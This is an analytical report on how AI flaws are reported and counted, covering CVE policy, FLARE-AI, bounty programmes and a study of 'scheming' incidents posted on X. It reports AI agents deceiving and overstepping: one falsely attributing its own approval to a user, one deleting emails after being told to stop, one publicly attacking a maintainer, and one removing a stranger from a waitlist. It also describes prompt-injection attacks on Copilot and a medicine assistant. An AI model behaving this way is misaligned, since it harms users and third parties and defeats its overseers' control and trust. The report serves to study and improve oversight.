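NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in models. It sorts most proposals for such CVEs into three groups. The first describes ordinary bugs in the software that loads or serves a model. For example, if opening a model file runs malicious code, the weights are not at fault, and a safer file format removes the danger. The second describes supply-chain tampering, which NVIDIA would track by other means. The third describes statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or misreading an image altered to fool the model.

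NVIDIA compares this last group to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. The database runs the commands as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed them on. NVIDIA thinks a model answering a malicious prompt is likewise working as designed, so the application should control access and filter the model's inputs and outputs.

It proposes two tests for a model CVE: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases. It makes an exception for a model with a deliberate backdoor, which an attacker creates by poisoning the training data, because the poisoned weights are a distinct file that people can identify and stop using.

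The medicine error fails the first test but does fairly well on the second. Products A and B, which share a model, failed far more often than Product C. If their shared model is the cause, the error is more specific to one model than the general attacks that NVIDIA dismisses are.

Spring and colleagues had already worked through what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers. They started with algorithms, using a notice from their own institute that attackers can make classifiers misclassify inputs at will if gradient descent, a standard training method, produced them. The authors went through the CVE rules of the time one by one:

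- **Is it a vulnerability?** Nobody owns gradient descent, so no supplier could settle the question. The authors suggested that an acceptable error rate might serve as a security policy, which an attacker would violate by making rare errors common.
- **How many vulnerabilities are there?** They knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so one number would cover every system that used it.
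- **Is it in scope and public?** It was both.

Under a strict reading of the rules, the flaw therefore qualified for a CVE number. Several of the authors and their colleagues still thought it belonged in a catalogue of general weakness types. Attackers can reach some models more easily than others. Many organisations must also promptly fix anything with a CVE number, but the only known remedy for this flaw was to add layers of protection around the model. The paper leaves open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

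The other thought experiment concerned trained models. Researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two popular systems for detecting people in images. A trained model is easier to treat as a product than an algorithm is, because it has a version and may stay in use for years. Advice can also be more specific. For example, a security manager could switch to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. But every trained model known in 2020 was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so every release would have had open CVEs. The authors also worried that researchers would become less willing to share models.

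These results support NVIDIA's second test. A number for a weakness that all models share gives users little to act on, and the Carnegie Mellon analysts, who work within the CVE system, reached much the same view. The SQL analogy is less convincing, because an application can reliably clean up database queries, whereas Spring and colleagues found that researchers quickly broke most proposed defences for models. If no application can make a model safe to use, rule 4.2.14 favours assigning one number to the shared source of the problem.

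Sometimes a supplier can also fix a distinct weakness by changing the model itself. Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in its Face ID login, by "improving Face ID machine learning models", though it released no details. Face ID is a security feature, so this example doesn't show that flaws in a chatbot's model should get CVE numbers. But the current rules recommend that CNAs agree when a supplier calls something a vulnerability.

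In practice, the programme has leaned towards NVIDIA's position. In October, the CVE Board (2025) heard that its AI working group had drafted an eligibility guide, and that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. About 1.05% were conventional flaws in the AI supply chain, and only 0.52%, or roughly 670 records, involved attacks specific to AI.

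### A CVE record for an AI assistant

CVE-2025-32711 concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's documents and email. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, reproduces the full record. An attacker without authorised access could plant instructions that made Copilot disclose information over a network. Microsoft, which is a CNA, reserved the number on 9 April 2025 and published the record on 11 June.

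The flaw met the requirements for a conventional security record because it threatened confidentiality in a named public product and the supplier agreed that it was a vulnerability. The record classifies it as an injection flaw and links to Microsoft's notice and a page by researchers at Aim Labs. It lists the Copilot application as the affected product and does not name a model. NVIDIA would also want the CVE assigned to the application.

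Copilot is a hosted service, so customers could not look up an affected version or install a new one. The version field contains only a dash, and the record has a tag for products that exist solely as hosted services. The record lists an official fix but omits the date the service changed, the attacker's text and any success rate. Someone who wanted to rerun the attack would have to find the details elsewhere, and the attack would probably no longer work.

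OpenAI (2025) became a CNA with a policy that excludes hallucinations, jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour or content, which it asks people to report through separate channels. It also generally assigns no numbers to problems on its own servers. OpenAI would therefore probably not assign a number to a flaw like Copilot's, although Microsoft did.

That exclusion is hard to reconcile with rule 4.2.3, which bars CNAs from rejecting a vulnerability solely because of the type of technology involved, including cloud products. OpenAI could reply that it is considering whether users need to act, and the rules do put more weight on publishing a vulnerability when other people have to act. A wrong answer like Product A's would fall outside OpenAI's policy in any case.

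### Which CVE norms suit user reports

Giving each report a stable number would help most. People copy, crop and repost failure reports until it is hard to tell whether two posts describe the same event. If the first user's report had a number, the second user could attach the 17 March results to it, and the supplier could cite it when announcing a fix. The number would stay the same as the record grew. The Copilot record, for instance, was still receiving updates in November 2026.

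A dispute mark would let a database keep a report that the supplier rejects, along with both sides' reasons. Some CVE Board members want a panel to make final decisions on disputes, while others prefer to show both views and let readers decide. Showing both views suits user reports better, because outsiders often lack the evidence to settle a dispute. Reruns in which the system behaves correctly would not justify the mark on their own, because they cannot refute the original report. The Board has also considered showing separately whether anyone has validated a record and whether anyone disputes it, and this distinction matters even more for user reports.

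The rule of one record per cause would prevent a single bad model from producing hundreds of entries, one for each app that uses it. However, users can rarely establish the cause. A sensible fallback is the CVE default of assigning separate records when it is unclear whether products share code. A database could open a record for each app, link the records, and merge them if the developer confirmed that the model was responsible. The CVE rules already allow mergers if the CVE Numbering Authority withdraws the redundant number and explains why.

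The idea of a fixed version does not transfer well to AI systems. The CVE format classifies a product as affected, unaffected or unknown, and encourages CNAs to list the versions with a fix. Product A's users have no version number to check. The format also has no natural place for a failure rate that falls from 60% to 20%. A dated count of runs would be more accurate than "affected" or "fixed".

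Keeping a failure secret until it is fixed would usually do harm. Product A can give the wrong dose without anyone attacking it, so secrecy would protect no one and would leave other parents unwarned. It would also stop others from rerunning the prompt while the product still behaved the same way. The hidden-text variation is different because publishing the text would show strangers how to make the assistant give the wrong dose. In that case, the user should warn people about the risk but send the working text only to the supplier until there is a fix.

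## The case for accepting every flaw in a standard form

If no child takes the wrong dose, the AI Incident Database would list Product A's answer as an issue at most, and the CVE list would not accept it. Yet the makers of Products A and B could act on what the user found. Supporters of open intake would let people report any AI flaw on one standard form and sort the reports afterwards. At present, whoever finds a flaw has to find out which organisations accept reports, work out which of them cover that kind of failure, and fill in a different form for each. Supporters argue that someone else should do this work.

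### The 2024 proposal and its trial

Cattell and colleagues called their 2024 proposal "coordinated flaw disclosure", after the security profession's coordinated disclosure. Each developer would extend its model card, the document that describes a model, to state the system's purpose and known limits. A user could then submit prompts and outputs that contradict the card, and the report would go through these steps:

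1. The developer checks that the samples bear out the report.
2. The developer decides whether the behaviour contradicts the card. It can also reject the report on statistical grounds, for instance because the samples are biased, or ask for more data.
3. If the developer rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data that the developer won't show the user.

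Cattell and colleagues included the panel because the developer is sometimes the only party able to confirm a flaw, and they did not want the developer to be the only judge too. They also expected people to use general-purpose models in ways that no card covered. Under their "common use" clause, once a set share of users relied on an assistant for a task, such as working out medicine doses, the card would have to cover that task.

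*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the proposal at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The organisers had deliberately given OLMo a model card with claims that no model could meet. A panel from the institute and its safety partner judged whether each flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation.

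One participant, who had a background in policy research, noticed that the card seemed to endorse using OLMo for legal advice. The participant showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up, so the panel changed the card to rule out that use. McGregor and colleagues count this as a success that should protect responsible users. But changing the card is a weak remedy for consumer products. Product A's developer could respond to the medicine report by writing that the assistant is not for calculating doses, and parents who never read the card would be no safer.

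The panel also found a mistake of its own in how the organisers had connected OLMo to a separate safety filter. The setup was more permissive than they had realised. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo to try again and refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal, which would have been safer. Participants couldn't see this setting, although it affected many of the flaws they reported.

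Later work relied less on the model card. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, including violations of unwritten policies. In their 2026 paper on FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues credit this decision to a 2025 paper by Longpre and others on flaw disclosure by people outside the company. Another 2025 proposal, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recommended centres that would pass on reports by tag. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged with its model Llama 3.3, and a government agency could subscribe to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

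### Twelve reporting systems compared

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The systems belonged to AI developers, incident databases and security bodies such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These are some of the forms, with FLARE-AI for comparison:

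| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security (on Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, content | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic (on HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
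| AI Incident Database | Everything | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Everything | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Nine had a way to make a report public, and eight had arrangements for sharing reports with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Only two forms, Google's and that of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, included a question about whether the finder had already gone public or was about to. That question is essential for user failure reports, most of which start as public posts.

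Most forms also lacked separate fields for the version, access route and location that developers need. For the invented medicine error, a form that records only the first developer's model would not distinguish Product A from Product B, even though they have different harnesses.

Many AI researchers did not know that these channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, existed. If specialists can't find the right form, a parent who has just seen an AI give a wrong dose is unlikely to find it.

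### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is an open-source web form that starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last question stops the report and brings up advice on which authorities to contact, because even possessing such evidence may be a crime. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database had any guidance on this.

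The other two answers sort the report into one of four types and determine which questions follow. The medicine example could produce any of them:

| Case (invented) | Harm already? | Open to misuse? | Type of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| User notices the wrong dose | No | No | Hazard |
| Child falls ill | Yes | No | Real-world incident |
| Hidden text in a web page can make Product A answer 15 | No | Yes | Vulnerability |
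| Hidden text does so, and a child falls ill | Yes | Yes | Security incident |

The reporter then fills in the rest of the form. Six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the class of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional. A reporter can fill in up to 30 fields, but questions about attackers appear only if misuse is plausible. Once the reporter has picked a product, the form shows the company policies that the flaw might violate.

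Several features of the form came out of the consultation. Users who don't know which model they used can answer "unknown" instead of guessing. The form also rates severity separately for individuals and for society, because academics pointed out that a failure, such as a wrong recipe conversion, can be minor for each person but serious across millions. A wrong medicine dose could score highly on both scales.

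At the end, FLARE-AI produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The user can download the file without sending it to anyone, or have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, databases and security bodies. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the user's answers, so it would suggest the first developer if the report named that developer's model. It does not keep a central copy by default, which protects reporters' privacy but means that it is not a public record. Someone else still has to publish the report and give it a stable number.

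Product B's users may not know whose model the app uses, and the company behind the app can't retrain the model. Delivering a report to several recipients solves this problem. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, suggest that app makers should either forward such reports to the model's developer, which a standard file would make easy, or disclose which AI services they depend on.

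### What it asks about reproduction

The optional fields in the FLARE-AI paper's appendix include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence, and a session identifier, which a developer could use to find the conversation in its logs. The form has no separate required field for the exact prompt, so a valid report might say only that "Product A gets children's doses wrong", which is less than a user failure report contains by definition.

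The form also has no obvious place for "6 of 10". The paper's sample report, about an attack that extracted part of a model's weights, gives the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon" and uses a paragraph of free text to describe how to repeat the attack, but it has no count of attempts. A careful user could type the number into the description, but software could not easily compare it with the second user's 2 of 10.

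Longpre and colleagues kept the required part of the form short because security researchers warned them that a long form would discourage reporting, although recipients wanted more detail. This compromise is sensible for a flaw that a developer can look up in its logs, but less so for a chatbot failure that may be gone in two weeks, because nobody can add the missing prompt and count later.

Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, better reports or faster repairs, which the paper leaves to future work. The evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions of the form to report flaws they had already found. The people consulted were mostly from North America and Europe. They included academics, developers, database staff and bug-bounty platforms, but no group of ordinary users. Some of the academics asked whether the form was meant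 for the public or for experts. Its designers say it is for both and explain technical terms to help the public, but their tests with experts don't show whether members of the public could complete it.

### The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is the closest existing public collection to what supporters of open intake want. It accepts user reports about any company's system and sorts them under security, ethics and performance. Product A's wrong dose would fit under performance, whether or not it harmed anyone. According to Longpre and colleagues, AVID's form has 13 to 19 fields, 6 of them compulsory, and does not allow anonymous reports.

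AVID does less after a report arrives. Longpre and colleagues found that it had no process for passing reports to the companies affected, and Cattell and colleagues noted in 2024 that neither AVID nor the AI Incident Database gave vendors a way to rebut an entry. FLARE-AI could help with coordination, since its reports convert to AVID's format and can go to the developer at the same time, but AVID would have to add a right of reply itself.

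### What developers accept through their own channels

The most direct route is to tell the company. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 96 of them, or 36%, had no reporting channel at all. Only 48 mentioned AI-related problems in their policies. The policies that did so were much more welcoming to some problems than to others:

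| Problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (planted text that hijacks a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false or invented answers) | 1 | 6 |

The medicine error would probably count as a hallucination. In explaining their exclusions, eight companies said they wanted more evidence of impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five excluded problems that people could not reproduce. Meta, for example, ruled out those that "cannot consistently be reproduced". If a company reads "consistently" strictly, it would exclude an error that occurs in 60% of runs.

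These policies cover security and bounty programmes, so a company may still accept reports of an excluded flaw elsewhere. Piao and colleagues describe eight companies, including OpenAI, that sent AI problems to a separate form or email address without offering a reward. Google likewise directs complaints about content away from its AI bounty. The reporter then has to know which channel to use, and has little way to find out what happened to the report.

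OpenAI's original bounty programme excluded reports about the content of prompts and responses unless they had a further, verifiable security impact, TechTarget reported. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a second programme for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities. It accepts attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's agent (an assistant that can take actions), if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain excluded, though OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for some kinds. Other flaws may earn a reward if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI could fix them with a specific step.

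The medicine error meets the condition about harm, but a company might say that nobody can correct one wrong fact without retraining the model. The 50% rule is convenient for the people who check reports but hard to defend as a measure of danger, because it would exclude an attack that works in 2 runs out of 10, no matter how many users the attack reached.

Reporting a flaw to a company can also keep the public from learning about it. Under its policy for security vulnerabilities, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and asks the finder to keep the details secret while it works on a fix. OpenAI also keeps the report confidential, sharing it only with relevant partners. These terms are suitable for reports of attacks but not of ordinary wrong answers.

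### Legal protection for reporters

People who test AI systems may break a company's terms of use or, in some cases, the law. A "safe harbour" is a company's promise not to take legal action against someone who tests its product in good faith and follows its rules. Piao and colleagues found such clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. Counting those with no policy, roughly one in five of the 264 companies offered a safe harbour.

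The risk falls mainly on people who try to make a product misbehave, such as someone who plants hidden text to see whether Product A follows it, rather than on a user who asks an assistant about a teaspoon ten times. A company's permission to test may cover only its own products. In its safety bounty, OpenAI tells people who test connections to outside tools to follow the terms of the companies that run those tools. Someone who tests Product B may similarly need to consider both the app maker's rules and the model developer's.

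OpenAI says it values the input of hackers acting in good faith, but that statement is not a legal commitment. McGregor and colleagues want policies that protect independent testers even where a company has no reporting programme. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also calls for safe harbour for testers who follow agreed rules. A standard form can't provide this protection, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that FLARE-AI does not settle researchers' liability. Anonymous reporting helps a little, but makes it harder for the recipient to ask follow-up questions.

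### Who would check all the reports?

Someone has to check every report that a form lets in, and recent experience in security suggests that this work can grow quickly. On 30 July, the CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on the surge in vulnerability reports that people produce with AI tools. Participants described at least ten times as many reports as before. In their summary, the organisers called triage (deciding which reports are real and which come first) the main bottleneck and repeatedly mentioned burnout. These are participants' impressions, and the organisers treated their survey as a trial run.

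Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported firmer numbers from speakers at two security conferences in Las Vegas the following week. GitHub had already issued more than 7,000 CVE numbers in 2026, and CISA's vulnerability team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time. GitHub's Madison Ficorilli said that many AI-written reports were obviously wrong early in the year, but that most were now valid. The wrong ones had become so convincing that a maintainer might find it easier to "fix" the supposed problem than to disprove it. Katie Noble, a member of the CVE Program's board, doubted that the programme could keep up, while CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said it would "find a way to scale".

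The flood of reports reached a system that excludes most of what FLARE-AI would accept, so narrow rules offer little protection. People can still send reports that break the rules, and someone has to read them to find out. But wider rules would surely bring in more reports to read. Chatbots have far more users than security software has researchers, and an AI agent could generate thousands of plausible failure reports overnight.

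FLARE-AI saves reporters from repeating their work when they send a report to several recipients, but it could add to the total work of checking reports because each recipient may check the same one. As an invented example, suppose that 100 people each send a report to five organisations, and a first look takes ten minutes. The organisations would spend more than 80 hours in total, compared with about 17 if one of them checked each report and shared the result.

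The DEF CON trial is a closer parallel than the CVE programme because participants were reporting the behaviour of a language model. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. At first, many participants submitted single prompts that had produced a bad answer, and the panel rejected these because one failure doesn't show a systematic flaw. To keep people engaged, the panel introduced $50 rewards for interesting single prompts alongside $500 for systematic evidence. This "opened the floodgates" to mass-produced jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying the smaller reward for them. Without a reward, people would have less reason to mass-produce reports for a standard form.

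### Sorting early and rerunning automatically

The simplest of three replies from supporters of open intake is that a well-designed form does some of the sorting. FLARE-AI's opening questions separate a child's illness from a wrong answer that nobody used, so an incident database could accept the first and ignore the second. But the sorting relies on what reporters say. Someone who wants attention can falsely claim harm, and an honest user may not know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw.

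Recipients can also check reports in stages. The DEF CON panel fully reviewed a report only after it had passed quicker checks, and the panel sent most reports back at the first stage. McGregor and colleagues recommend adding a reputation system, so that people with a record of good reports get through more easily. This would suit professional testers better than a parent who only ever reports one failure.

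Software can do some of the early checking. At the CVE forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described MINT, a tool under development that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist. It also assesses the report's quality and writes a summary for a human to review. A version for chatbot failures could check that the named product existed on the stated date and that the report includes a prompt and an answer. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned the forum that automated triage can assess a finding incorrectly, fail silently, or be manipulated. Automated triage is therefore safer for ranking reports than for rejecting them.

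The most promising reply is that a computer can rerun the prompt. Cattell and colleagues proposed that a disclosure system should verify reported behaviour automatically, keep the samples from accepted reports, and retest them periodically, since a flaw fixed in one version may return in the next. Forum participants said that AI was already helping them reproduce software bugs. Many chatbot failures should be easier to reproduce, because there is no attack to reconstruct. A program could ask Product A the teaspoon question ten times and count how often it answers 15.

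Rerunning a reported failure works best when the right answer is known. At DEF CON, the panel often had to decide whether an output was harmful at all, which could depend on the user's purpose or on a country's culture and laws. A rerun may also lack the conditions that caused the failure. A program that uses the developer's API won't have Product A's system prompt or the first user's settings or memory.

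A negative result therefore shouldn't close a case. A rule that required the failure to appear in half the runs would discard the first user's true report if the rerun took place on 17 March. It would be better to add the new count to the database and lower the report's priority. For this to work, a form such as FLARE-AI would have to require the exact prompt and the number of attempts for chatbot failures, which would raise its compulsory fields from six to eight.

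## The case for counting many unverified reports together

Medicine regulators have worked for decades with reports that they cannot check individually. If one patient develops jaundice a week after starting a new tablet, the tablet may have caused it, but so may many other things. If many patients report jaundice after taking that tablet, and few report it after taking other medicines, the regulator has good reason to investigate. Some researchers want to study AI failures the same way, by collecting many user reports and looking for patterns that no single report could establish.

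### How drug regulators find a signal

The UK set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, to collect reports of suspected side effects from medicines. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs it today. Patients and health workers can report a side effect without proof that the medicine caused it.

The number of reports is a poor guide to risk, because many side effects go unreported and popular medicines attract more reports. Regulators therefore compare reports with other reports. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Suppose a database holds these reports (invented figures):

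| | Jaundice | Any other reaction |
|---|---|---|
| New tablet | a = 15 | b = 285 |
| All other medicines | c = 200 | d = 19,800 |

PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)) = (15 / 300) / (200 / 20,000) = 5% / 1% = 5

Jaundice's share of reports is five times as large for the new tablet as for other medicines. If twice as many people took the tablet, a and b would both tend to double and the ratio would stay the same, so the regulator doesn't need to know how many people took it. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 is a possible signal if it is based on three or more reports and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. Assessors then examine the cases and look for other evidence. The ratio alone cannot show that the tablet causes jaundice, let alone that it makes jaundice five times as likely.

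A database of AI failures could use the same formula. Suppose that 12 of 400 reports about Product A concern wrong medicine doses, compared with 40 of 4,000 reports about other products (these figures are also invented). The PRR is 3, which would justify rerunning dose questions on Product A even if nobody had checked any of the 12 reports. But the calculation also needs reports of other kinds of failure (b and d), which a collection restricted to one kind would lack. This is an argument for open intake, which FLARE-AI offers.

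### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has tried pooling user reports on a large scale. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what an AI system's developer or user intends. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may involve only the secrecy or only the differing goals, as when an agent openly ignores an order to stop.

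Earlier evidence of scheming came mostly from experiments, which critics said were artificial or pushed the models into misbehaving. Incident databases were little help because they rely on the news. Posts by users describe real use, and researchers can collect them within minutes.

The study covered posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The search retrieved posts that mentioned AI, contained an image or a link to a saved chat, and used a word suggesting either scheming ("sneaky", "without permission") or alarm ("yikes", "terrifying"). Software then narrowed them down:

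| Stage | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed screening by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Unique incidents after the removal of duplicates | 698 |

The researchers instructed the screening model to keep borderline posts, so it let through many irrelevant ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then used a rubric to score each remaining post, including its images. Fewer than 1 in 200 reached the threshold of 5.

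| Score | What the post contains | Unique incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Nothing relevant, or an ordinary error, a joke or deliberate misuse | Not counted |
| 2 | A claim with no evidence | Not counted |
| 3 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation is at least as plausible | Not counted |
| 4 | Evidence of unusual behaviour, but with gaps or unclear context | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence, with innocent explanations less plausible, but partial, minor or of doubtful credibility | 516 |
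| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | The same, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which had not called for anything like this. In another incident, Claude wrote a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then attributed the message to the user.

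The invented medicine error would score 0 or 1, because the instructions treat a confident wrong fact as an ordinary mistake. It might score 5 if Product A had also claimed to have checked a conversion table that it never opened. The observatory's count therefore doesn't measure how often assistants give wrong answers, although someone could use the same method to count those.

### How the study removed duplicates

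One striking failure can produce dozens of posts. The researchers merged these in three stages:

1. **Similar wording.** Software compared the words in short summaries of the posts and grouped those that were alike. This turned 895 posts into 809 groups.
2. **Same product and action.** It then merged groups that shared a product and a type of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if the posts fell within 60 days and their wording was at least slightly similar. This left 690 groups.
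3. **Review of large groups.** A further check of every group with three or more posts split two groups and merged two others, for a final total of 698. The paper calls this a manual review, but its list of software gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool.

Merging posts about the same incident kept repeated stories from inflating the total. For example, 112 posts described an agent that deleted a user's emails despite orders to stop, and these were counted as one incident. Counted separately, they would have made up an eighth of the total.

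It also made mistakes. The third stage split five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents, although by the paper's own descriptions one was a round-up of failures by several agents and two were later reports of events already on the list. The earliest post seems to describe a database deletion that *Fortune* had covered in July 2025, months before the study period began. Because the researchers dated incidents by their posts, an old failure could add to a later month's total. A few such errors hardly matter among 698 incidents, but nobody reviewed the groups with only two posts.

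### Can a model score the posts reliably?

To test the scoring, two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

Here O_ij is the number of posts that one rater scored i and the other scored j, and E_ij is the number expected by chance. A value of 1 again means perfect agreement. Because the formula squares the difference between scores, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

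The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, the highest of the nine, and its scores barely changed when it rated the posts again. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concluded that it had exceeded the agreement between humans. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the consensus was usually the average of two scores, and an average is less erratic than either expert's scores alone.

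A larger concern is that kappa penalizes one-point disagreements only lightly, while the count depends heavily on them. Almost three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so if the model scored every incident one point too high, the total would fall from 698 to 182.

The 52 posts also differed from those the model had to sort. The researchers picked them to include examples of each behaviour, whereas genuine cases were very rare among the 183,420. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one irrelevant post in 400 (an invented rate), it would produce about 460 false reports, roughly half of the 895, and a test on 52 posts would probably not reveal the problem. Drug regulators can tolerate many false reports if they are spread evenly across medicines, but a headline total includes them all.

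### The 4.9-fold rise

The study's most widely reported result is a trend. The researchers compared the first and last 32 days of the period:

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The two lower rows show that people were talking more about AI, but incidents grew much faster, so more discussion alone does not explain the rise. The PRR formula, with months in place of medicines, gives (319 / 53,449) / (65 / 31,159), or about 2.9. A post that passed screening was therefore nearly three times as likely to yield a new incident at the end of the period as at the start.

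This comparison partly addresses the concern about false positives. If the model wrongly accepted a constant share of irrelevant posts, false incidents would have grown only about 1.7-fold, in line with the number of posts, so the trend is more reliable than the total.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts and estimated growth of about 47% a month. After they adjusted for the volume of scheming-related posts and negative posts about AI, their estimate works out at about 27% a month, which is still rapid. The tests make it very unlikely that the rise was due to chance, but they can't identify its cause.

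### Later figures

The project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July, and 1,664 in the year so far, according to the Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (IT之家, 2026). In one recent case, an agent acting for a gym member in Australia removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class to give its user the place. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that the user had not known about it.

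Headlines focused on the near-doubling of incidents from June to July, but both months were below the 319 incidents that the study found in the 32 days to 12 March. If the total of 1,664 covers January to July, the first five months averaged 240 incidents each, so June was unusually quiet and July only moderately busy. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) gives November as the start of the monitoring. Even if the total starts there, the average before June was 171 incidents a month, still more than June's 158.

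InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, nevertheless described the latest two months as the highest on record. Going by these figures, that can't be true of June. The observatory may have changed its search or scoring since the study, which would make the older and newer counts incomparable. If a monitoring project wants people to follow its trend, it should rescore some old posts whenever it changes its method, and publish both the old and new scores.

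According to Eastern Eye, the observatory said that most of its cases caused no significant harm but that a growing share fell into its higher severity categories. The number of users affects this share less than it affects the total number of cases. The share could still grow because of what people choose to post, since users who have seen many minor failures may stop reporting them.

### From reports to rates

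Common Dreams (2026), a US news site, told its readers that AI models were scheming against users "nearly five times as often" as in October. The study had measured something else, the number of incidents that people posted and the search found. That number depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures that users post and the search finds

Any combination of changes that multiplies to 4.9 would produce the same result. Here are three (all invented):

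| Change in uses | Change in failure rate | Change in share posted and found | Change in recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | × 4.9 | × 1 | × 4.9 |
| × 3.5 | × 1 | × 1.4 | × 4.9 |
| × 7 | × 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 4.9 |

In the last row, the count rises almost fivefold even though the systems have become twice as reliable. Nobody outside the AI companies has the figures needed to tell which row is closest to the truth. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that to estimate how prone models are to scheming, they would need to know in how many interactions a model could have schemed but did not.

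Use of agents almost certainly grew. The paper lists releases during the study period, including the open-source agent framework OpenClaw in November 2025, new Claude and Gemini models, and several versions of OpenAI's Codex. An agent with access to files and email can also fail in more ways that the study would count than a chatbot can. Someone who switched from a chatbot to an agent that winter might have complained just as often, but about deleted files instead of wrong facts. Neither of the study's two comparison series would correct for this, because both count complaints in general. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a US consumer group, told Common Dreams that aggressive marketing would lead more people to use AI for riskier tasks. This would also raise the count, even if the models stayed the same.

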